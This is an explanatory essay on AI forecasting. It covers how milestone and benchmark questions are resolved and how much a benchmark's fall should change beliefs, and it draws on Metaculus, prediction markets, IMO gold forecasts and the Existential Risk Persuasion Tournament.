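# Forecasting when AI benchmarks fall and what their fall would mean

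## Milestone questions and the two things they can ask

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot do yet. Much of it concerns milestones, which are results an outsider can check, such as a test score, a contest medal or a completed list of tasks. A milestone question asks whether or when an AI system will achieve such a result. Many milestones come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark "falls" when a system first reaches the score or result specified in a milestone question.

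One milestone question that attracted a lot of betting was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high school students. Contestants have two days to write full proofs for six problems, human experts grade the proofs, and roughly the top 8% of contestants receive gold. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reported that this was just enough for gold.

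People then disagreed about what the result meant. Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, described gold as "a longstanding grand challenge in AI" in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). The article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came out less than three weeks later. Its author did not dispute the score or the date but took nearly the opposite view, arguing that the medals revealed little because earlier systems could already solve problems as hard as those five.

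Forecasting whether AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) raises two questions. The timing question is whether and when the event will happen. The significance question is how much the event should change someone's beliefs about something else, such as whether AI can do original mathematical research. A person can answer the two independently. One commenter under the forum post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gave a 30–35% chance of a win by an AI with no training on past contest problems, and in the same comment denied that winning would mean AI had beaten humans at mathematics. According to the notes to Kalshi's real-money contract *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, experts disagreed about what a gold medal would signify, but the payout depended only on whether AI won one.

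### Surveys, platforms and markets

An expert survey is the simplest way to collect forecasts. A research team asks AI researchers for dates or probabilities and publishes a summary, usually the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five researchers answer 2026, 2028, 2031, 2045 and 2090, the median is 2031, and it would still be 2031 if the last answer were 2500. Surveys reach people who know the technology first-hand, and repeating the questions shows how opinion changes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the weakness of surveys is that knowing about AI does not mean having a track record of predicting it.

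Forecasting platforms build a track record for each forecaster. On Metaculus, a website open to anyone who registers, users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question or spread their probability over a range of dates for a "when" question. The site combines these entries into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is known, the site scores every forecaster. Over many questions, the scores show who forecasts well. An opinion poll about people's worries can't show this because its questions have no right answers.

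A prediction market combines forecasts through a price instead of a median. Traders buy shares that pay one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an even chance expects to get 50 cents back, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% bets against the event, which pushes the price down. People read the price at which trading settles as a probability, so 30 cents means about 30%. A confident trader with a large stake moves this price more than a hesitant one with a small stake, whereas a simple median counts every forecaster equally. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency. Manifold's question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% at one point while betting was still open.

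Prediction markets react to news faster than annual surveys do. Sarma and colleagues point out that these markets do badly on distant events, because a bet on something decades away ties up the bettor's money until then, and a rich trader can easily distort a market with few participants.

### How a question resolves

A question resolves when someone with the authority to do so declares the answer. On platforms and markets, that person applies resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* shows why these rules are needed with the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" It has no single answer, because the driverless taxi company might be said to expand when it issues a press release, when it gets a testing permit, or when a passenger first pays for a ride, and these events may be months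 apart.

Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question. They choose "Yes" or "No" if they can, "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question doesn't hold. Forecasters get no score for ambiguous or annulled questions.

Wording can change the answer to a question about the olympiad medal. On Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covered several school olympiads and resolved Yes for mathematics. Another question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required that at least some people outside the laboratory could run the model. It resolved No on 29 July. Polymarket's contract, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, relied on two outside projects to decide the outcome. One was the AIMO Prize, a $10 million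 fund for open mathematical AI, which pays only entrants who share their work publicly, and Google and OpenAI had used experimental models of their own. The last trades listed for the Polymarket contract priced a Yes share at a tenth of a cent, presumably because the traders had read the rules.

A forecaster who had predicted "yes, by July" would therefore have been right on one site and wrong on another, even though the models and the six problems were the same.

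### What a score stands for

A school sets an algebra exam to find out whether a pupil can do algebra in general, not just the twelve questions on the paper. The thing a test is meant to measure, here her ability in algebra, is called the construct. Operationalization means turning the construct into something checkable. "She knows algebra" becomes "she gets 70 marks or more on the June paper", much as "AI is good at mathematics" becomes "an AI wins gold at the Olympiad". Construct validity, which psychologists have long studied, is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the ability.

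We can also use the exam to measure significance precisely. Suppose a teacher thinks it equally likely that a pupil knows algebra and that she doesn't. He gives her a 90% chance of passing if she knows it and a 30% chance if she doesn't. His forecast that she will pass is the average of the two, 60%. If she does pass, his belief that she knows algebra should rise from 50% to 75%. The size of that change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is if she knows algebra than if she doesn't. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or three.

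Now suppose the exam paper leaks, and all pupils have a 90% chance of passing, however good or bad their algebra. The teacher's forecast of a pass rises from 60% to 90%, but the likelihood ratio drops to one, so a pass doesn't change his opinion of her algebra. No one could tell from the forecast alone that a pass had stopped being evidence of her ability.

AI benchmarks can leak too, when a model's training data contain the test problems or close variants of them. Medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are also hard to interpret because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants did. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) warned before the contest that people and AI systems find different problems hard. If a year's problems are hard for the contestants but easy for AI systems, a gold medal is a much weaker sign of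 an AI's ability than it would be in another year.

### Why forecasters want checkable events

Forecasters ask about exams mainly because they couldn't score the answers if they asked the interesting question directly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run large forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, had panels of readers translate newspaper columnists' verbal predictions into numbers. Tetlock (2015) reported in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* that readers took a phrase like "distinct possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so a columnist who uses it can claim success whatever happens.

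A number and a checkable event remove that escape. The tournaments used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with one for an event that happened and zero for one that did not. Low scores are good. Consider a forecaster who privately believes that an event has a 70% chance:

| Probability she reports | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Penalty she should expect |
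|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster's best policy is to report what she believes, because both exaggerated confidence and excessive caution count against her. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that even the most opinionated participants became a little more cautious after entering a tournament. This modest claim is believable, since people tend to check their work when they know someone will mark it.

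All of this fails if the parties can argue afterwards about what happened. Question writers therefore use Tetlock's clairvoyance test. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could give a definite answer by looking into the future. *'Operationalizable' questions*, a guide for people who propose questions, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example that fails. The clairvoyant could see everything that will happen to the United States and still need to know what the asker meant by "decline".

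### Resolvable or relevant

The questions that pass the test are often not the ones people worry about most. Tetlock described a "tradeoff between rigor and relevance". Policymakers wanted to know whether the eurozone would hold together, but tournaments could include questions about Spanish bond yields, which are only slightly relevant. He repeated the critics' comparison to a drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there.

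Metaculus's advice to question writers illustrates the drawback. Metaculus rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and recommends asking for the country's score in the 2050 edition of the *Freedom in the World* report. The replacement is a better question because anyone will be able to look up the score, but it is no longer about collapse. A country can lose points for years without collapsing, and it could presumably collapse between two editions.

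AI forecasters face the same difficulty with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for systems that match people across most kinds of work. Forecasting platforms cannot resolve a question about "reaching AGI" as worded, so they substitute concrete criteria. Sarma and colleagues think this tends to make market forecasts earlier than survey forecasts that use broader definitions, because narrow criteria are easier to meet.

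Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, distinguishes three ways a question can go wrong. An uncompelling question is too dull or unimportant for forecasters to bother with. An ambiguous question leaves room for argument about the answer. A misaligned question may be perfectly clear, but its wording doesn't match its intent. His example is a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract resolved No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. If forecasters had expected the department's silence, their probabilities would have reflected its press policy, and the asker would have learned little about missiles. They apparently did not expect it, so the asker got useful forecasts and the forecasters bore the loss.

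Letting a trusted person decide how a question resolves can bring the resolution back in line with the question's intent, but forecasters must then guess what that person will decide. The Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either of the two researchers whose disagreement had prompted it acknowledged success. One of them, Paul Christiano, still felt obliged to publish a long list of clarifications about time limits, partial credit, the translation of problems into formal language and how many attempts a company might make, though he said he doubted that several of these issues would come up.

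Another response is to ask several imperfect questions instead of looking for one perfect one. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend a portfolio in which some questions are easy to resolve but may not be relevant, and others clearly matter but may never resolve cleanly. Tetlock had earlier proposed clusters of small, checkable indicators that each bear a little on the same large issue. For example, to learn whether China was becoming more aggressive, forecasters would ask about naval clashes, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending together.

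In the discussion at Tetlock's class, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each of those events might have its own local cause and that together they need not add up to aggression. Tetlock agreed that the answers would only tip the debate one way or the other. How far they tip it depends on how much weight each indicator deserves, so the significance question comes up again for every item in the cluster. He suggested asking the disputants about this before the events occur. Each side would state how probable an event is if its own view is right and how probable it is if the rival view is right, which gives a likelihood ratio that nobody can quietly revise later.

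## How one date conceals disagreement about meaning

Following Tetlock's suggestion would yield more information than surveys and platforms usually ask for. Basic probability theory shows how much of a forecaster's opinion is lost when the forecaster gives only a date.

Let A be the event that a certain benchmark falls by 2030. Let S be a further claim that people care about, such as that AI systems will be doing original mathematical research by then. A forecaster who answers the milestone question gives P(A), her probability that the benchmark falls in time. Her probability for the further claim, P(S), depends on two more numbers. P(S|A) is the probability she gives S on the assumption that the benchmark falls, and P(S|not A) is the probability she gives S on the assumption that it doesn't. They combine like this:

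P(S) = P(A) × P(S|A) + P(not A) × P(S|not A)

P(S) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, and P(A) supplies only the weights. Someone who knows that P(A) is 0.5 and knows nothing else can't rule out any value of P(S) from 0 to 1. Consider three forecasters:

| Forecaster | P(A) | P(S) if A happens | P(S) if A doesn't happen | P(S) overall | Likelihood ratio of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
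| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

Forecasters 1 and 2 give the same answer to the milestone question, but Forecaster 1 gives S a nearly even chance and Forecaster 2 gives it a one in eight chance. Forecasters 1 and 3 give very different answers to the milestone question but think S is equally likely.

The likelihood ratios follow from the other numbers. Forecaster 1 gives A and S together a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. She gives S a probability of 0.45, so the probability of A if S is true is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89. She gives A without S a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of A if S is false is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. The ratio of 0.89 to 0.18 is 4.9. The same steps for Forecaster 2 give 0.60 and 0.49, and a ratio of 1.2. If the benchmark falls, Forecaster 1 goes from 45%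 to 80% on S, while Forecaster 2 goes from 12.5% to 15%.

Forecaster 3 also has a ratio of 1.2, but for a different reason. She thinks the benchmark will very probably fall whether S is true (0.98) or false (0.83), so its fall would raise her probability of S only from 45% to 49%. If the benchmark were still standing at the end of 2030, her probability would drop to 9%, whereas Forecaster 2's would hardly change with either outcome.

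Waiting for the result won't necessarily settle the argument between Forecasters 1 and 2, who are now 32.5 percentage points apart on S. If the benchmark falls, they will be 65 points apart, and if it doesn't, they will agree on 10%. Both think these outcomes are equally likely, so they should expect an average gap of 32.5 points, the same as today. Whenever two people give A the same probability, the average gap they should expect after learning the outcome is at least as large as their current gap.

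### Forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accuracy in past tournaments, worked on questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the organisers rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written reasons. The same people forecast both benchmark scores within a few years and human extinction by 2100.

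By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
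| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report median dates for the olympiad gold of 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts, which were ten and five years too late. These four misses aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models probably caused all of them. But Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the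 superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

Over all 38 questions, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Climate questions probably help explain this. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

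The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether people's accuracy on the resolved short-run questions correlated with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a weak test, since only a few of the questions were about AI and the participants' scores barely distinguished the groups. There is a hint of a pattern between whole groups. The experts forecast the AI benchmarks more accurately and were also more worried, giving a median 3% chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, against 0.38% for superforecasters. But the two groups differ in too many ways for one comparison to be strong evidence.

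In any case, the formula gives a reason not to expect a strong correlation. Forecasters were scored on P(A) in the resolved questions, but a view of extinction risk also depends on P(S|A), which can't be scored using any benchmark result. Forecaster 2 could find she was badly wrong about the date, raise P(A) from 0.5 to 1, and still put S at only 15%.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they assumed that AGI or "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070. For a claim this improbable, the multiplier is nearly the same as the likelihood ratio, so they treated these milestones as substantial evidence about extinction. Quadrupling their 0.38% forecast would still raise it only to about 1.5%, which is half the experts' figure, and the experts were not assuming AGI by 2070. Different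 expectations about timing may explain some of the gap between the groups, but probably not all of it.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less flattering explanation. Four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, barely moved either side. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which the paper takes as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when nobody will soon prove them wrong. This may be right, but people who agreed about near-term milestones and sincerely disagreed about what follows from them would produce the same pattern of forecasts, so the pattern alone can't show that anyone reasoned badly.

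### Three ways to lose a disagreement

People who give the same forecast for an AI milestone sometimes expect quite different consequences. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents look together for evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 people who thought a catastrophe caused by AI very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups almost agreed on whether "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Their medians for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, were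 0.12% and 20%.

If only AI this powerful could cause such a catastrophe, dividing the second pair of numbers by the first gives a P(S|A) of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The calculation is crude, because a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's probabilities should be, but it leaves a more than hundredfold difference to explain.

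Some of this gap may be about timing after all. A question with a deadline of 2100 can't distinguish someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 from someone who expects it in 2090. The two groups may also have pictured different things. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that both sides could agree that meeting the definition would be a big deal and still disagree about how far AI had really advanced if AI met it. When the organisers asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

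Survey results can also hide disagreement when some respondents answer about the concept a question names instead of its written criteria. Imagine two researchers who both expect AI to pass a certain list of tests in 2030 and to replace most office workers in 2050. A survey asks when AI will pass the tests but calls this "human-level AI". One researcher goes by the list and answers 2030, while the other goes by the name and answers 2050. The results show a twenty-year disagreement between two people who agree on both forecasts. Two people who disagree could just as easily give the same date.

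A survey that the XPT organisers ran after the tournament suggests that an outcome's name affects how likely people say it is. The organisers asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which they defined purely by economic growth, as world output in some year exceeding 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. They also asked, without mentioning AI, how likely growth of that size was by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Yet Hadshar reports that the experts' median was 16% for transformative AI by 2070 and 10% for the same growth by 2100. Among the specialists in AI, the figures were 15% and 5%. The label may have led people to think about impressive AI and forget the growth figure, or they may just have been careless, since nobody was paying for accuracy in this survey. Whatever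 the cause, some of the variation in such answers comes from how people read the question rather than from what they expect from AI.

The third loss happens when someone reports the median date under the name of the construct. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a post about the institute's standing panel of experts, states in a heading that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100, with a median of 2050. The panellists had been asked for the probability that more than half of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. A panellist could answer that by predicting her colleagues' opinions, whatever she thought of the technology herself. The post puts AGI in quotation marks, but people who repeat the date may well drop them.

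The XPT superforecasters' median of 2060 for "advanced AI" is just as easy to misreport. They were asked about a system that could pass four specified tests, one of which was learning an old Atari game quickly. In the later survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. The two forecasts are consistent if they thought the four tests were much easier than AGI. A newspaper that quoted 2060 as their date for AGI would attribute to them a view that most of them rejected.

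### When developers aim at the benchmark

The same news can change both P(A) and P(S|A), as the leaked exam paper did for the teacher. Suppose Forecaster 1 learns that several developers have started training their systems specifically for the benchmark. She now thinks the benchmark is much more likely to fall by 2030, but she has no new reason to believe that AI will be doing original research. She could end up with the same numbers as Forecaster 3, with her P(A) rising from 0.5 to 0.9, her P(S|A) falling from 0.80 to 0.49, and her P(S) staying at 0.45. The main change is that she used to give systems an 18% chance of reaching the score if S was false, and now she gives them an 83% chance.

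FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with results at the end of 2024. OpenAI's o3 model had by then raised the best score from 2% to 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark from Epoch AI and had access to all the problems and solutions except 50 held-back questions. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it gave forecasters who knew about it reason to expect high scores sooner and to treat them as weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

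Developers also affect the date by deciding what to publish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were basically right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more, a much better result than in the XPT. The exception was Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, many thought laboratories would be reluctant to report high scores on a test like this. Their forecasts were therefore partly about what laboratories would publish, and a low forecast didn't necessarily mean that the respondent thought AI was bad at hacking.

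An early fall can also mean more than one on schedule. If a general-purpose system reaches the score years ahead of schedule without being prepared for the test, the early date is evidence of broad ability. The right adjustment for an early date therefore depends on why the benchmark fell early.

### Planning with only a date

For some plans, the date is all that someone preparing for AI progress needs. A school that sets take-home essays needs to know when AI will be able to write an essay that passes. It makes no difference to the school whether the essay shows understanding, since pupils will be able to hand it in regardless. The school's plan depends only on A, not on any further claim S.

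But most people who ask about mathematics medals are planning for something else. Suppose a research funder can spend $2 million now on preparing for S. The preparation will save $10 million if S is true and nothing if it isn't, so the money is well spent if P(S) is above 20%. Forecaster 1 expects the preparation to save $4.5 million, so she would spend the money. Forecaster 2 expects it to save $1.25 million, so she wouldn't. Waiting for the benchmark to fall doesn't help, because Forecaster 2 would still expect a saving of only $1.5 million. The funder therefore can't decide whether to spend the money by asking either forecaster for a date.

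One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration made a better version of the objection, writing that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". When the possible loss is enormous, even a small probability justifies an expensive precaution, so people can disagree widely about P(S) and still support the same policy. This is a good reason not to seek precision for its own sake. But the sceptic was comparing two values of P(S), and nobody could have derived either from the date of a milestone. The two groups' dates for AI displacing humans were also 405 years apart, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend this decade.

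### Adding more questions

Averaging forecasts can make P(A) more accurate, but it does nothing for P(S|A), which nobody has stated. This is the problem with another reply, that the quirks of individual milestones will cancel out if forecasters answer enough questions. In the XPT, taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, because one person's overestimate of a score offsets another's underestimate.

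More questions can make the problem worse. Suppose that three benchmarks fall, each with the same likelihood ratio as before and each providing independent evidence about S. Forecaster 1 multiplies her odds on S by 4.9 three times and goes from 45% to about 99%. Forecaster 2 multiplies hers by 1.2 three times and goes from 12.5% to about 21%. The gap between them grows from 32.5 points to about 78, even if they agreed about every date. If the benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, both forecasters will move less, but there is still no reason to expect their views to converge.

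The tournament participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They still disagreed about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues and their participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that could resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. The best of them would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

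That result concerns one question at a time, and several together might have a larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how participants would respond to combinations of events, because the events are not independent and it didn't ask how they were related. To find out, it would have to ask forecasters what they would conclude if several of the events happened together, since agreement on each event's date doesn't show this.

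There may also be fewer separate sources of evidence than there are questions. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 quantitative results on 62 selected AI systems. Of these results, 52 came from a single programme run by METR, a research group that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. Costa squared each source's share of the results and added up the squares, which gave 0.542. Dividing one by this number gives 1.85, so although the record has 16 sources, it is about as concentrated as if it had fewer than two of equal size. The sample is not a census, and other collections may be more varied. But if the programme's tasks favour AI systems in some way, all 52 results will share the bias, and averaging them will not remove it.

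## Definition by checklist: the Metaculus questions on general AI

A question writer can combine several milestones into a checklist and ask when a single AI system will satisfy every item. A well-known example is the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). About 1,800 people have made forecasts on it since it opened in January 2020.

Anthony hoped to narrow a very wide spread of expert opinion. In one survey that he mentions in the background text, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), half of the AI researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later. He defined his own system by four things it must do, all of which he thought a typical college-educated person could do easily:

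- reliably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading;
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
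- learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all four. Anthony wanted to exclude a combination of separate programs, so the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress while playing the game.

The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, or if developers say confidently and credibly that a system they already have could meet the criteria. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses will vote. The answer is the date of the first public description of the system, even if people agree only later that it qualified.

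A developer could therefore settle the question with a statement, but only one about the tasks on the checklist. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Neither remark was about the checklist's tasks, such as the SAT papers or the Atari game, and the question stayed open.

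### What the four items stand for

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The judge can ask about anything, so a gap anywhere in the program's knowledge or reasoning may give it away, which makes the test a plausible measure of generality. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, argues that this item is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent looking for weak points. In the Loebner finals, four judges each questioned a program and a person in four 25-minute rounds. No program ever won silver, which required fooling half the judges.

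AI systems have passed easier versions of the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, but the judges were students and online volunteers, not experts. A program can also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In an example from the forum post, a program that knows the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that has no idea. Developers also train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could expose an intelligent one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber doubted the contest from the start, arguing in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

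A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The checklist uses these schemas to test common sense. Anthony suggests using WinoGrande, a large set of such sentences, on which OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 in March 2023. A Google model reached 96% in 2022, but Google had trained it on WinoGrande's own practice sentences. That score is weaker evidence of common sense because a model trained this way can learn the quirks of the set. The schemas may add little to the checklist, because judges in past Loebner contests asked questions of this kind, and a system that could win silver would probably do well on them.

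OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics. The 75th percentile in 2016, the year Anthony gives as a guide, was 600. He presumably limited the number of SAT exams in the training data to stop models from relying on memorised answers. But developers train large models on huge collections of web text, which almost certainly contain more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a full list of what they used. A model that can win gold at the mathematical olympiad would easily score well on the SAT, but outsiders might be unable to confirm that it met the limit on training data.

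Montezuma's Revenge tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar with little practice. The player has to fetch keys and open doors while avoiding traps, and the game gives almost no points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. Researchers at Uber got a program through the first level by 2019, but it returned to saved positions and needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a more efficient method that made real progress within 20 million steps, though still far short of 24 rooms. If each step covers four frames, as is usual in this research, 20 million steps is about 370 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

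General-purpose models had a different problem. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly worked out from the screen that it needed the key, but couldn't control the character well enough to get it, and scored zero against a human player's 4,753. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and later agents have done much better at other games. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, December 2026) reported that an agent had finished a long modern game using only the pixels on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Its makers had trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. Anthony's wording doesn't make clear whether practice on other games counts towards the 100 hours.

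### The slowest item sets the date

A checklist is complete only when every item on it has been met. Suppose forecasters give each of the four items an even chance of being met by the end of 2027. The chance that all four will be met by then is about 6% (0.5⁴) if the items are independent, and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Independent items would each need a probability of about 84% to give an even chance of meeting all four. A forecaster who considers only how hard a typical item is will give too early a date.

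When some items are nearly certain, the forecast depends mostly on the others. If three items are at 99% and the fourth is at 50%, the chance of meeting all four is 48.5%, and making the first three certain would raise it only to 50%.

The slowest item on the checklist may be slow because nobody is working on it. Suppose an existing system would have a 95% chance of exploring all 24 rooms, but there is only a 40% chance that anyone will try this under the question's rules and publish the result by the deadline. The chance of a published success is then 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%, and it depends mostly on whether anyone runs the test. A better model that was certain to succeed would raise it only to 40%, while a hobbyist who was certain to run the test and publish the result would raise it to 95%.

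Hobbyists can affect when a game benchmark falls. On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a very difficult text-based dungeon game, on its third attempt. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first recorded win by an agent built on a language model. It happened because a blogger who had never won the game himself had been trying to get models to win it since January. Academic researchers often don't need all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used only the first room, where the agent earns 100 points for the key and 300 for the door, because that was enough to compare learning methods.

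Combining items does have a real advantage, which is that it makes success stronger evidence. Suppose a truly general system has a 90% chance of passing any one item, and a narrow system has a 40% chance. Assume for now that the items are independent. The last two columns show how strongly each outcome favours a general system, as a likelihood ratio:

| Test | General system passes | Narrow system passes | Ratio if it passes | Ratio if it has not passed |
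|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| All four items | 66% | 2.6% | 26 | 0.35 |
| All four, with a 40% chance that anyone tries the last | 26% | 1.0% | 26 | 0.75 |

Passing all four items is far better evidence of generality than passing one. An item that people may never attempt doesn't weaken that evidence if they are equally likely to attempt it with either kind of system. But it makes the absence of a pass almost uninformative, because the ratio in the last column, 0.75, is close to one. The fact that the question is still open is therefore only weak evidence that we don't have weakly general AI.

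The ratio of 26 also depends on independence. If a developer trained one network specifically for the four tasks, the network could pass them all without being able to do much else, and the ratio would fall towards one.

### Common faults in AI questions

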